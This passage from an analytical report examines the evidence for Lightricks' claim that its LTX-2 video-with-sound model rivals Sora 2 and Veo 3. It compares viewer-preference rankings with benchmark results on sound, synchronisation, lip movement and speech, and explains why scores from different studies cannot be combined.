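The voters in these rankings heard no sound. Lightricks acknowledged this in the press release, and HaCohen and colleagues reported the result under "Video-Only Benchmarks". The launch claim covered video and sound together, so the November ranking can support only the video part. The evidence for the sound part is the unpublished internal study.

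According to the press release, Lightricks also "engages" Artificial Analysis for testing before launches. This suggests a business relationship, although Artificial Analysis says it accepts no compensation for listing a model or for favourable results.

By March 2026, LTX-2 Pro's score had fallen to 1132.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *LTX-2 Pro Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis*. Newer models and different voters had entered the ranking, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that viewers had changed their minds. For the image-to-video ranking without sound, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* counts public votes only up to 1 January 2026, and votes from screened evaluators after that. In June, LTX-2 Pro still had the highest score of any open-weights model for text-to-video without sound, at 1134, while the overall leader, HappyHorse-1.0, had 1357. LTX-2 Pro's gap to first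 place had grown from 16 points to 223 in about seven months.

### Was the ranked model the one people could download?

Artificial Analysis must have tested the hosted service, because Lightricks did not release the weights until January. HaCohen and colleagues apply the result to LTX-2 in general, but they do not explain how the Pro mode relates to the released files.

The hosted service could produce different results from the model weights. Its maximum clip length doubled between October and January, so Lightricks was still making changes. A hosted service can also rewrite the user's prompt or run extra refinement that a person with the weights would have to set up. Under its current rules, Artificial Analysis turns on prompt enhancement if the developer recommends it.

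Viewers could have settled this by comparing clips that both versions made from the same prompts. That test is no longer possible with new clips, because Lightricks removed LTX-2 from its paid service in August 2026.

### Rankings with sound

Artificial Analysis also keeps separate rankings for clips with sound. It currently requires evaluators to play each clip for at least eight seconds before voting and asks them to wear headphones. It sets all clips to the same average loudness so that no model wins by being louder. About one in five comparisons is a check with an obvious answer, and Artificial Analysis discards all votes from a session that fails these checks.

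LTX-2 did far worse here. In the June 2026 text-to-video ranking with sound, its two modes were 21st and 22nd of 23.

| Model | Elo score, with sound | LTX-2 Fast's expected share | LTX-2 Pro's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 1094 | 28% | 25% |
| Sora 2 (December) | 1080 | 30% | 27% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1072 | 31% | 28% |
| Wan 2.6 | 1029 | 36% | 33% |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 976 | 43% | 40% |
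| LTX-2.3 Pro | 958 | 46% | 42% |
| LTX-2 Fast | 929 | – | 46% |
| LTX-2 Pro | 904 | 54% | – |

The ratings had confidence intervals of about ten points either way, so chance can't explain the gaps of 143 to 190 points between LTX-2 and the Sora and Veo models. Based on the ratings, viewers would be expected to prefer Veo 3.1 to LTX-2 Pro three times out of four. Lightricks made its claim about Veo 3, which isn't in this ranking, but Veo 3.1 was already on sale when the technical report came out.

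The ranking dates from five months after the claim but is still a reasonable test of it, because newer competitors can lower a model's rank without changing how it does against Sora 2 Pro. The available versions could have changed, however. For example, the Sora 2 entry marked "December" came out after the November ranking, though Sora 2 Pro is listed with its original September 2025 release.

Sound seems to be much of LTX-2 Pro's problem. Four of the leading models appeared in both June text-to-video rankings, one with sound and one without, and LTX-2 Pro did worse against all four when evaluators could hear the clips.

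| Opponent | LTX-2 Pro's expected share, without sound | With sound |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 34% | 25% |
| grok-imagine-video | 36% | 27% |
| Dreamina Seedance 2.0 | 31% | 15% |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 22% | 15% |

The two rankings use different votes and possibly different prompts, so the comparison is imperfect. But the shift is always in the same direction and ranges from 7 to 16 percentage points. A good result without sound, like the one in November 2025, therefore poorly predicted how people would rate the complete clips.

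In the August 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, LTX-2 Fast ranked 28th of 31 models with a score of 929, and LTX-2 Pro ranked last with 871. Veo 3.1 scored 1084. Alibaba's Wan 2.6, a closed model, ranked below LTX-2 Fast with 892.

In both rankings with sound, evaluators rated LTX-2 Pro lower than LTX-2 Fast, although Pro used more computation, cost more and was sold by Lightricks as the higher-quality mode. The gap was 25 points for text-to-video and 58 for image-to-video, well outside the intervals. Without sound, the two modes were within four points of each other.

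### Arena's votes on the downloadable model

The other large site for comparing models by viewer preference is Arena, formerly LMArena. According to Arena, visitors enter their own prompts, receive clips from two anonymous models and vote for one. Artificial Analysis writes its prompts in advance to cover a set list of uses and skills. Arena's prompts are closer to what people want, but nobody controls how difficult they are.

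Arena added "ltx-2-19b" on 29 January 2026, about three weeks after Lightricks released the weights, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The name refers to the 19-billion-parameter download, so Arena probably tested the open model and not the Pro or Fast service, but it doesn't indicate whether this was the full or distilled version.

OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) reproduces Arena's scores from February:

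| Model | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Audio | 1370 ± 14 | 1395 ± 11 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1368 ± 10 | – |
| Veo 3 Audio | 1340 ± 12 | 1331 ± 11 |
| Sora 2 | 1340 ± 9 | – |
| Veo 3 | 1256 ± 11 | 1254 ± 10 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 1130 ± 15 | 1167 ± 9 |
| LTX-2 19B | 1110 ± 12 | 1114 ± 8 |

LTX-2 came 29th of 33. By these scores, it should win 21% of text-to-video votes against either Sora 2 or Veo 3 with sound, and 18% against Sora 2 Pro. This is the most direct independent test of the launch claim, because it includes the models Lightricks named and dates from the month after the technical report.

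Arena ranks clips with and without sound together, and sound clearly helps. Veo 3 Audio scored 84 points more than the entry listed as Veo 3, enough to win 62% of votes against it. Voters may not have heard LTX-2's soundtrack, since its entry has no "Audio" label, but neither does Sora 2's. If LTX-2's clips were silent, the fairer comparison is with Veo 3 without sound, and LTX-2 should still win only 30% of those votes.

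More surprisingly, LTX-2 did no better than Wan2.2-A14B, the model it was supposed to replace at a fraction of the generation time. For text-to-video, the two models' February intervals overlap. Arena (2026) scored LTX-2 at 1122 and Wan2.2 at 1130 on 6 March. By 12 May, when LTX-2 had more than 42,000 votes, the scores were 1135 and 1133, which is a tie. For image-to-video, Wan2.2 was 53 points ahead in February, and the intervals don't overlap. Wan2.2 got these scores with silent clips.

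On Artificial Analysis, LTX-2 Pro won 60% of votes against the same Wan2.2 model. The hosted Pro mode may have been better than the download, or LTX-2 may handle Artificial Analysis' carefully written prompts better than those typed by Arena's visitors. The second explanation is plausible because HaCohen and colleagues trained LTX-2 on exhaustive descriptions of each clip, but the scores alone can't show which is right. Arena's result is more relevant to someone planning to run the weights at home.

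### A rival developer's comparison with LTX-2.3

*Speed by Simplicity* (Chern, Teng and colleagues, 2026), by the developers of the open model daVinci-MagiHuman, reports the most detailed published study of viewers' preferences involving an LTX model. Ten people each judged 100 pairs of clips comparing daVinci-MagiHuman with LTX-2.3 and 100 comparing it with Ovi 1.1. They picked the better clip in each pair or called a tie, based on overall quality, synchronisation and naturalness.

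| Opponent | daVinci-MagiHuman preferred | Opponent preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.3 | 60.9% | 21.9% | 17.2% |
| Ovi 1.1 | 80.0% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

Only 1,000 of the 2,000 comparisons involved LTX-2.3. If those votes were independent, the 60.9% figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But they came from ten people, whose tastes may not be typical, so the real uncertainty is larger. Excluding ties, daVinci-MagiHuman won 74% of the votes against LTX-2.3, equivalent to a lead of about 180 Elo points.

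Chern and colleagues also measured how clear the generated speech was by counting the share of words that a speech-recognition program got wrong when transcribing it. The error rate was 14.60% for daVinci-MagiHuman, 19.23% for LTX-2.3 and 40.45% for Ovi 1.1. Automatic scores for the picture were nearly equal, with LTX-2.3 slightly ahead on physical consistency.

Like Lightricks, Chern and colleagues were testing their own model, daVinci-MagiHuman, which they designed mainly for clips of people. They don't give LTX-2.3's settings or describe the prompts that the ten raters saw. If most of the prompts asked for someone talking, the test covered what daVinci-MagiHuman does best. Still, they published the number of raters and comparisons and the win rates, which is much more than Lightricks did.

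The results also give some support to Lightricks' statement that LTX-2 was well ahead of Ovi, although the study used later versions of both models. Viewers preferred daVinci-MagiHuman to Ovi by a much wider margin than to LTX-2.3, so LTX-2.3 should beat Ovi. By the Elo formula, it would win about 71% of votes against Ovi, again leaving out ties.

Chern and colleagues did not time LTX-2.3. On one H100, the distilled version of their model, daVinci-MagiHuman, makes a five-second clip in 2 seconds at 256p and 8 seconds at 540p. At 1080p it takes 38.4 seconds, including 31 to raise the resolution and 5.8 for decoding. Even without decoding, that is about twice the time estimated for the distilled LTX-2. Viewers may prefer daVinci-MagiHuman, but there is no sign that it is faster.

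### LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 in late 2026

Lightricks' newer models have done better. In August, LTX-2.5 Fast scored 1043 in Artificial Analysis' ranking for image-to-video with sound, 114 points above LTX-2 Fast. It should win 44% of votes against Veo 3.1, which nearly meets the definition of "comparable" suggested above.

Artificial Analysis has since introduced new prompts and a new reference point. The table gives late November scores for clips with sound from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* and *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*.

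| Open-weights model | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1159 ± 13 | 1133 ± 15 |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | 939 ± 14 | 912 ± 16 |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | 938 ± 14 | 911 ± 16 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro | 885 ± 15 | 840 ± 17 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 836 ± 16 | 832 ± 17 |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the August ones, but we can compare the gaps to a third model. In image-to-video, LTX-2.5 Fast went from 29 points behind Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) to 88 points behind, so its expected share of votes against Kling fell from 46% to 38%. The new prompts probably explain much of this drop. Artificial Analysis writes them to separate the best models, with large movements and several subjects interacting, and LTX-2.5 may handle such scenes less well.

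Lightricks has also lost its lead among open models. MiniMax H3, which a Chinese company released in July, should win 78% of votes against LTX-2.5 Fast in both rankings.

Arena's changelog has no entry for LTX-2.3 or LTX-2.5 up to 26 October 2026, so its visitors' votes cover only the original LTX-2. On 1 December, Arena ranked Sora 2 Pro 14th, Veo 3.1 with sound 15th and Wan2.2-A14B 45th among 51 text-to-video models. Sora 2 Pro scored 1368 and Veo 3.1 scored 1364, both almost unchanged since February. The leader, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, scored 1541. In Arena's image-to-video ranking of the same date, MiniMax H3 was third, 15 points behind the leading closed model.

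## Quality measured by sound, synchronisation, motion and prompt-following

Votes show which clip people prefer but not why. LTX-2 did worse in the rankings once voters could hear its clips, which could mean unclear speech, late footsteps or sounds that don't suit the scene. To find out, researchers score each aspect of quality separately, mostly with software because human raters are slow and expensive. The order of the models changes from one aspect to the next.

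### What the common measures count

Most measures in this table come from *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 prompts for testing models that generate video with sound.

| Part of quality | A common measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Picture realism | Q-Align, an AI model trained on people's ratings, scores how good the video looks | Whether the clip shows what the prompt asked for |
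| Motion and physics | VideoPhy2-AutoEval, another AI model, scores how smoothly and plausibly things move | Whether the right thing happens |
| Prompt-following | An AI model checks the clip against a list of questions, and the score is the share it passes | Anything nobody wrote a question about |
| Sound quality | Audiobox Aesthetics predicts how listeners would rate the recording | Missing or unsuitable sounds |
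| Intelligible speech | Word error rate compares a transcript with the script | Who is speaking, and how natural it sounds |
| Timing of sounds | DeSync estimates the delay between sound and picture | A wrong sound at the right moment |
| Lip movements | SyncNet compares mouth movements with speech | Every other sound, and the words themselves |

If the script has $N$ words and the transcript has $S$ wrong words, $D$ missing ones and $I$ extra ones, then the word error rate (WER) is

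$$\text{WER} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Physics is hard to score because a video can move smoothly and still show an impossible result. If a lump of sodium falls into water and sinks quietly, the movement may look right, but real sodium would react violently. Zhou and colleagues test this by omitting the outcome from some prompts. One describes a Newton's cradle without saying how many balls should swing out, so the model has to supply the correct number. The models they tested produced attractive pictures and sound but made frequent errors in speech, physics and on-screen text. Every model failed to produce the musical notes requested.

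Synchronisation is the hardest of these to measure. DeSync uses a network called Synchformer to estimate one delay for the whole soundtrack. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AVC-REWARD* that a soundtrack may include music or a narrator, which don't need to match any movement but still affect the estimate. AV-Align matches sudden sounds with peaks in movement, so it can penalise a legitimate off-screen sound, such as a doorbell. ImageBind, which measures how similar the sound and picture are in meaning, can give a high score to a clip with one badly wrong sound if the rest fits.

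### LTX-2 against Sora 2 and Veo 3.1

Apart from the preference arenas, SyncBench appears to be the only test that includes LTX-2 itself and both closed rivals. It measures only synchronisation, defined broadly to include whether a sound suits the event. In *Beyond Time Shifts*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 185 prompts through six models, including Sora 2, Veo 3.1, LTX-2 and Alibaba's closed Wan 2.6.

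They trained their own judge, a small Qwen language model that can process video and sound, to predict which of two soundtracks people would choose. To collect the training data, they gave 2,267 real videos to ten models that add sound to silent footage, and 20 people compared the resulting soundtracks in pairs, about 306,000 times in all. The judge agreed with people on 72% of pairs, compared with 61% for DeSync, 55% for AV-Align and 50% for guessing.

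Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 scored highest with this judge, and Qian and colleagues describe a "synchronization gap" for LTX-2. The older measures ranked the same models differently. The judge's scores count against the launch claim that LTX-2 was comparable to the closed models, at least for matching sound to events. But the judge receives only 12 frames a second, at 140 by 140 pixels, so it can hardly assess lip movements, and it was trained on real footage, not generated pictures.

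Qian and colleagues also generated several LTX-2 candidates for each scene and kept the one that scored best on a given measure. Selecting by DeSync reduced the average estimated delay from 1.08 to 0.16 seconds. But the judge trained on people's choices scored these clips lower than randomly chosen ones, at an average of 0.44 instead of 0.88, and AV-Align also fell, from 0.070 to 0.054. Optimising LTX-2's output for one measure of synchronisation can therefore make it worse by another.

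### LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 against Veo 3.1

Lightricks' later models come much closer to Veo 3.1 in a larger test. For *CAST-BENCH*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 prompts, 100 for each of nine kinds of sound source, and ran each prompt three times per model. They scored the clips on 18 measures, some from specialised programs and some from Qwen3 models answering set questions. Five measures count for 10% of the total score each, and the other 13 make up the remaining half.

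The table shows results for the 439 prompts that ask for a single continuous shot. Higher is better except where marked.

| Measure | LTX-2.3 | LTX-2.5 | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture aesthetics | 0.828 | 0.914 | 0.951 |
| Plausible motion | 0.911 | 0.896 | 0.970 |
| Correct on-screen text | 0.703 | 0.650 | 0.858 |
| Consistent faces | 29.8 | 48.3 | 51.2 |
| Sound quality | 6.67 | 6.99 | 7.04 |
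| Requested sounds present | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.697 |
| Delay between sound and picture (lower is better) | 0.183 | 0.294 | 0.255 |
| Lip delay (lower is better) | 1.11 | 3.15 | 0.83 |
| Mouth shapes match the speech | 5.09 | 3.77 | 4.41 |
| Lines match the right speaker | 7.86 | 7.56 | 6.80 |
| Correct words | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.700 |
| **Total out of 100** | **73.6** | **73.6** | **74.5** |

Veo 3.1 scores higher on picture quality, but LTX-2.3 makes up most of the difference with speech, so their totals are almost equal. Clip length may be one reason for LTX-2.3's advantage in speech. Liu and colleagues used eight-second clips for Veo 3.1 and roughly ten-second clips for the others, so Veo had less time to fit in the same dialogue. They also noticed that models often cut off long lines.

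A gap of 0.9 points is weak evidence that one model is better than another. When Liu and colleagues scored three other models on only part of the prompt set, their total scores changed by up to nearly three points.

Viewers don't seem to weigh these measures the way CAST-Bench's total does. Artificial Analysis' voters preferred Veo 3.1 to LTX-2.3 by roughly two to one, and they clearly preferred LTX-2.5 to LTX-2.3, although CAST-Bench gives those two the same total. LTX-2.5 has better picture quality and steadier faces than LTX-2.3 but less accurate lip movements, and voters probably preferred it because people notice a better picture more than a slight lip error. CAST-Bench's prompts also spell out every subject, sound and line of dialogue, which may suit Lightricks' models because the company trained LTX-2 on exhaustive descriptions.

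All the models that could make several shots scored lower on the 461 prompts that asked for them. LTX-2.5 came last of nine with 56.1, just behind Veo 3.1 with 56.9, while the leader, Seedance 2.5, scored 73.2. Although multi-shot video was its main new feature, LTX-2.5 scored only 0.490 for producing the requested number of shots, compared with 0.981 for MiniMax H3, another open-weights model.

### LTX-2 against other open models

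The most detailed test of the original LTX-2 comes from a competitor. *MOVA* (SII-OpenMOSS Team, 2026) compares the team's own open model, also called MOVA, with LTX-2, Ovi, and Wan2.1 combined with MMAudio, a separate model that adds sound to finished video. The test used the 600 prompts of Verse-Bench, each with a starting image, and the team's own set of 132 harder scenes, including conversations. All models ran at 720p with their developers' recommended settings.

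| Measure | LTX-2 | Ovi | MOVA | MOVA, extra guidance | Wan2.1 + MMAudio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and varied sounds (Inception Score) | 3.07 | 3.68 | 3.94 | 3.81 | 4.04 |
| Speech quality (DNSMOS) | 3.64 | 3.52 | 3.67 | 3.75 | – |
| DeSync (lower is better) | 0.451 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.370 | 0.260 |
| Sound fits picture (ImageBind) | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.277 | 0.297 | 0.317 |
| SyncNet distance (lower is better) | 7.26 | 7.47 | 8.05 | 7.09 | – |
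| SyncNet confidence | 6.11 | 6.38 | 6.59 | 7.45 | – |
| Errors with several speakers (lower is better) | 0.220 | 0.436 | 0.149 | 0.218 | – |

LTX-2 beat Ovi on five of the seven measures, which mostly supports Lightricks' claim that LTX-2 is ahead. The gap is wider in CAST-Bench, where LTX-2.3 scored 73.6 and Ovi scored 62.3.

In the two SyncNet rows, LTX-2's lip-sync is better than that of MOVA without extra guidance on distance but worse on confidence. Distance is the mismatch between mouth and speech at the best possible alignment, and confidence is how much better that alignment is than the others. A clip can therefore have a fairly large mismatch even at its best alignment and still score high on confidence if the other alignments are much worse.

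MOVA's developers used DeSync, ImageBind and SyncNet to choose its training clips, then used the same measures to compare the finished models. This gave MOVA an advantage, and some of its lead may come from training on clips that scored well on these measures. The Inception Score and DNSMOS weren't used to choose clips, and the difference between MOVA and LTX-2 on DNSMOS is small.

LTX-2 compares least well with the others on the clarity and variety of its sounds. Its audio format may be part of the reason. LTX-2 compresses sound sampled 16,000 times a second, which can't hold frequencies above 8,000 hertz, and a later network fills in frequencies up to 12,000. MOVA works with sound sampled 48,000 times a second, enough for the whole range of human hearing. The missing range matters little for vowels but more for cymbals, breaking glass and the hiss of an "s". However, MOVA's sound is mono,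 while LTX-2's is stereo.

### Wrong speakers, rare languages and vague prompts

HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that LTX-2 can give a line to the wrong character when several people talk. The last row of the MOVA table partly tests this. A program transcribes the dialogue, labels each voice, and compares what each voice said with each character's lines:

$$\text{cpCER} = \min_{\pi}\frac{\sum_k \text{edits}\big(\text{script}_k,\ \text{speech}_{\pi(k)}\big)}{\sum_k \text{length}(\text{script}_k)}$$

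Here $k$ stands for a character, "edits" counts the letters changed, added or deleted, and $\pi$ is a pairing of voices with characters. The program tries every pairing and keeps the one with the fewest errors. LTX-2's error rate was 22%, half Ovi's but higher than MOVA's 15%.

Because the program picks the best pairing, it doesn't detect when two characters swap all their lines. It detects a voice that changes halfway through a speech, or two people who share a voice, but it may miss the fault that HaCohen and colleagues describe, in which the wrong character speaks.

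MOVA's lead over LTX-2 also disappears when MOVA's developers turn on extra guidance between sound and picture. This improves synchronisation but raises MOVA's error rate from 15% to 22%, apparently because the prompt's instructions about who says what have less influence on the output. LTX-2 uses similar guidance by default, so 22% for each is probably the fairer comparison. Turning this guidance down might improve LTX-2's dialogue, although nobody seems to have tested it.

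CAST-Bench has a stricter test, in which one AI model identifies who is speaking from the audio and another compares the voices and lines with the cast list. LTX-2.3 beat Veo 3.1 on that test, so the weakness isn't unique to Lightricks. LTX-2.5 still has the weakness, and its average sound score in single-shot speech scenes fell from 75.8 with one speaker to 68.8 with several, the largest drop among the nine models compared. Veo 3.1's score fell from 76.2 to 70.6.

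HaCohen and colleagues also warn of less accurate speech in languages and dialects that were rare in the training data. Outside tests provide little evidence on this. Liu and colleagues' 100 speech prompts cover nine languages, but 79 use English or Chinese, leaving an average of three for each of the others.

LTX-2's sound and picture can also disagree when the prompt is vague, a weakness Lightricks doesn't mention. If someone asks for "a musical instrument", the model has to generate the sound and picture of the same instrument. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Co-Generation*, generated 100 clips for each prompt with LTX-2, LTX-2.3 and two other open models. One program identified the instrument, animal or type of person in the picture, and another did the same for the sound. Agreement fell as the prompts became less specific. With the vaguest prompts, agreement for most of the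 models was close to that from pairing soundtracks and pictures at random.

The link between LTX-2's audio and video streams helps sound and picture match, and they matched much less often when Jung and colleagues blocked it. When they prompted only one stream for, say, a guitar, the other also produced one more often than chance, but far less often than when it received the same prompt. Lightricks justified joint generation by arguing that sound and picture need information from each other, but much of the agreement seems to come from both streams following the same detailed prompt, so it helps to name the guitar in the prompt.

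### Veo 3 against Sora 2

The two closed models, Sora 2 and Veo 3, are about equally good overall, according to the best test with human raters. In *Omni-Judge*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 300 prompts at random from a collection written by real users and had six PhD students rate the resulting videos from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Sora 2 | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 4.32 | 4.49 |
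| Video aesthetics | 3.81 | 4.22 |
| Audio quality | 4.19 | 3.98 |
| Audio aesthetics | 3.37 | 3.47 |
| Picture follows the prompt | 4.73 | 4.45 |
| Sound follows the prompt | 3.82 | 3.77 |
| Sound suits the picture | 4.01 | 3.98 |
| Sound, picture and prompt fit together | 4.02 | 3.92 |
| Timing of sound and picture | 3.41 | 3.60 |

Sora 2 averaged 3.97 and Veo 3 averaged 3.99. Sora 2 followed the prompt more closely, while Veo 3 looked better, partly because Sora 2's colours flickered and its motion sometimes froze. Both had their worst or nearly worst scores for timing. In one Sora 2 clip, someone spoke without moving their lips, and in a Veo 3 clip, a keyboard clicked while nobody typed.

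Liang and colleagues also had an AI model rate the same clips. It was good at judging whether the sound and picture fitted the prompt, but worse than conventional measures at judging video quality and timing, because it processed too few frames. CAST-Bench avoids much of this problem by using specialised programs to measure timing.

*VABench* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 778 text prompts and 521 starting images, but its scores come from software. It tested the cheaper Veo 3 Fast, not the standard Veo 3. The table gives some of the results for text prompts, along with those for a Wan2.2 model with added sound.

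| Measure | Sora 2 | Veo 3 Fast | Wan2.2-5B + MMAudio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual realism (1–5) | 4.81 | 4.77 | 4.65 |
| Visual questions passed | 80% | 81% | 64% |
| Audio questions passed | 81% | 80% | 59% |
| Speech quality and naturalness | 2.67 | 3.07 | 2.16 |
| Audio aesthetics | 2.87 | 3.54 | 2.84 |
| Lip synchronisation | 2.66 | 3.29 | 1.40 |
| DeSync (lower is better) | 0.717 | 0.518 | 0.543 |

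Veo 3 Fast's large lead in audio aesthetics comes partly from how the score is calculated. Hua and colleagues subtract points for complexity, so a soundtrack with speech, traffic and music can score lower than an equally well-made simple one. The students in Liang's study rated Veo 3 only slightly ahead on audio aesthetics.

Sora 2's timing may also be better than its poor DeSync score suggests. Liang and colleagues noticed that Sora 2 sometimes added a narrator when the prompt didn't describe any sound, and a narrator's voice can distort the DeSync score. But the students also put Veo 3 ahead on timing. In *BRITE* (2026), a benchmark of implausible scenes with about 100 clips per model, Veo 3.1 scored 0.63 for synchronisation and Sora 2 scored 0.55. With so few clips, that gap could be due to chance, but a Veo model came out ahead in all three tests, which used different methods.

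*BRITE* scores Sora 2 higher on carrying out the requested action (0.65 to 0.58) and on producing the right sounds (0.76 to 0.69). This fits Liang's finding that Sora 2 follows prompts more closely, though VABench rates the two about equal.

### Wan2.2 with and without added sound

Wan2.2 isn't designed to generate sound, so its silent clips shouldn't count as failures. A fair test either ignores sound or pairs Wan2.2 with a separate sound model.

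Wan-AI reports that Wan2.2-A14B beat leading commercial models "across most key evaluation dimensions" of Wan-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that Alibaba created and that doesn't measure sound. The model card dates from July 2025, so those commercial models can't have included Sora 2 or LTX-2. As with Lightricks' internal study, the developer chose the test on which it reported a win. Arena's voters, however, preferred Veo 3 without sound to Wan2.2-A14B by about two to one.

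VABench adds sound to Wan2.2's videos with either MMAudio or a similar model, ThinkSound. It tested Wan2.2-TI2V, the 5-billion-parameter version, rather than the A14B model that Lightricks compared with LTX-2. The pictures looked almost as realistic as those of Sora 2 and Veo 3 Fast but matched the requested details much less often. As measured by DeSync, the sounds were better timed than Sora 2's, but lip synchronisation was far worse. MMAudio can time the sound of a hammer blow to a finished video, but it can't produce intelligible speech, as the MOVA developers note.

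MOVA gives a better idea of what the larger Wan2.2 can do. Its developers started from the A14B model, added a 1.3-billion-parameter audio network and trained everything together for 42 days on 1,024 processors. MOVA matched or beat LTX-2 on most measures. This suggests that Wan2.2's main disadvantage in quality was its lack of sound, and that its picture network was a good enough base for a competitor. But few users could afford that training, and MOVA keeps the lightly compressed video format that was the main reason for Wan2.2's slow diffusion steps.

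### Why the scores can't go in one table

No benchmark outside the preference arenas appears to have tested LTX-2, Veo 3, Sora 2 and Wan2.2-A14B together. The table shows which versions each benchmark covered.

| Benchmark | Lightricks | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyncBench | LTX-2 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 | Wan 2.6 |
| CAST-Bench | LTX-2.3, LTX-2.5 | Veo 3.1 | – | Wan2.7 |
| MOVA | LTX-2 | – | – | Wan2.1 + MMAudio |
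| VABench | – | Veo 3 Fast | Sora 2 | Wan2.2-5B + sound model |
| Omni-Judge | – | Veo 3 | Sora 2 | – |
| BRITE | – | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 | – |

DeSync scores from different studies are not reliably comparable. Combining the results from the MOVA developers and Hua's group would rank LTX-2 best for timing at 0.451, ahead of Veo 3 Fast at 0.518 and Sora 2 at 0.717. But Qian and colleagues got 1.08 for randomly chosen LTX-2 clips with the same measure, which would put it last. Wan with MMAudio scored 0.260 in one of the first two studies and 0.543 in the other, though with different versions of Wan. The choice of prompts can change a score more than the choice of model, because a barking dog is easier to synchronise than a waterfall. Scores also depend on clip length, settings and which part of the clip the program examines, and Hua and colleagues used only the first and last 4.8 seconds.

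Comparing two models through a third avoids some of these problems because each pair is tested under the same conditions. In VABench, Veo 3 Fast was slightly better synchronised than Wan2.2-5B with MMAudio. In the MOVA study, Wan2.1 with MMAudio was much better synchronised than LTX-2. Together, these results suggest that Veo 3 is better synchronised than LTX-2. SyncBench supports this, but CAST-Bench, which also uses Synchformer, found a shorter delay for LTX-2.3 than for Veo 3.1.

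The model in the middle of the chain isn't the same in both studies, and the first link is a narrow win that different prompts could reverse. A chain deserves some trust if the middle model has the same version and settings throughout, both links use the same measure, and both gaps are wide. None of the chains from LTX-2 to Sora 2 or Veo 3 in these benchmarks meets all three conditions. The direct evidence on LTX-2 is limited to viewers' votes and SyncBench's 185 prompts, which cover only synchronisation. For motion, prompt-following and speech, the nearest substitute is CAST-Bench's comparison of Veo 3.1 with two models that Lightricks released after making the claim.
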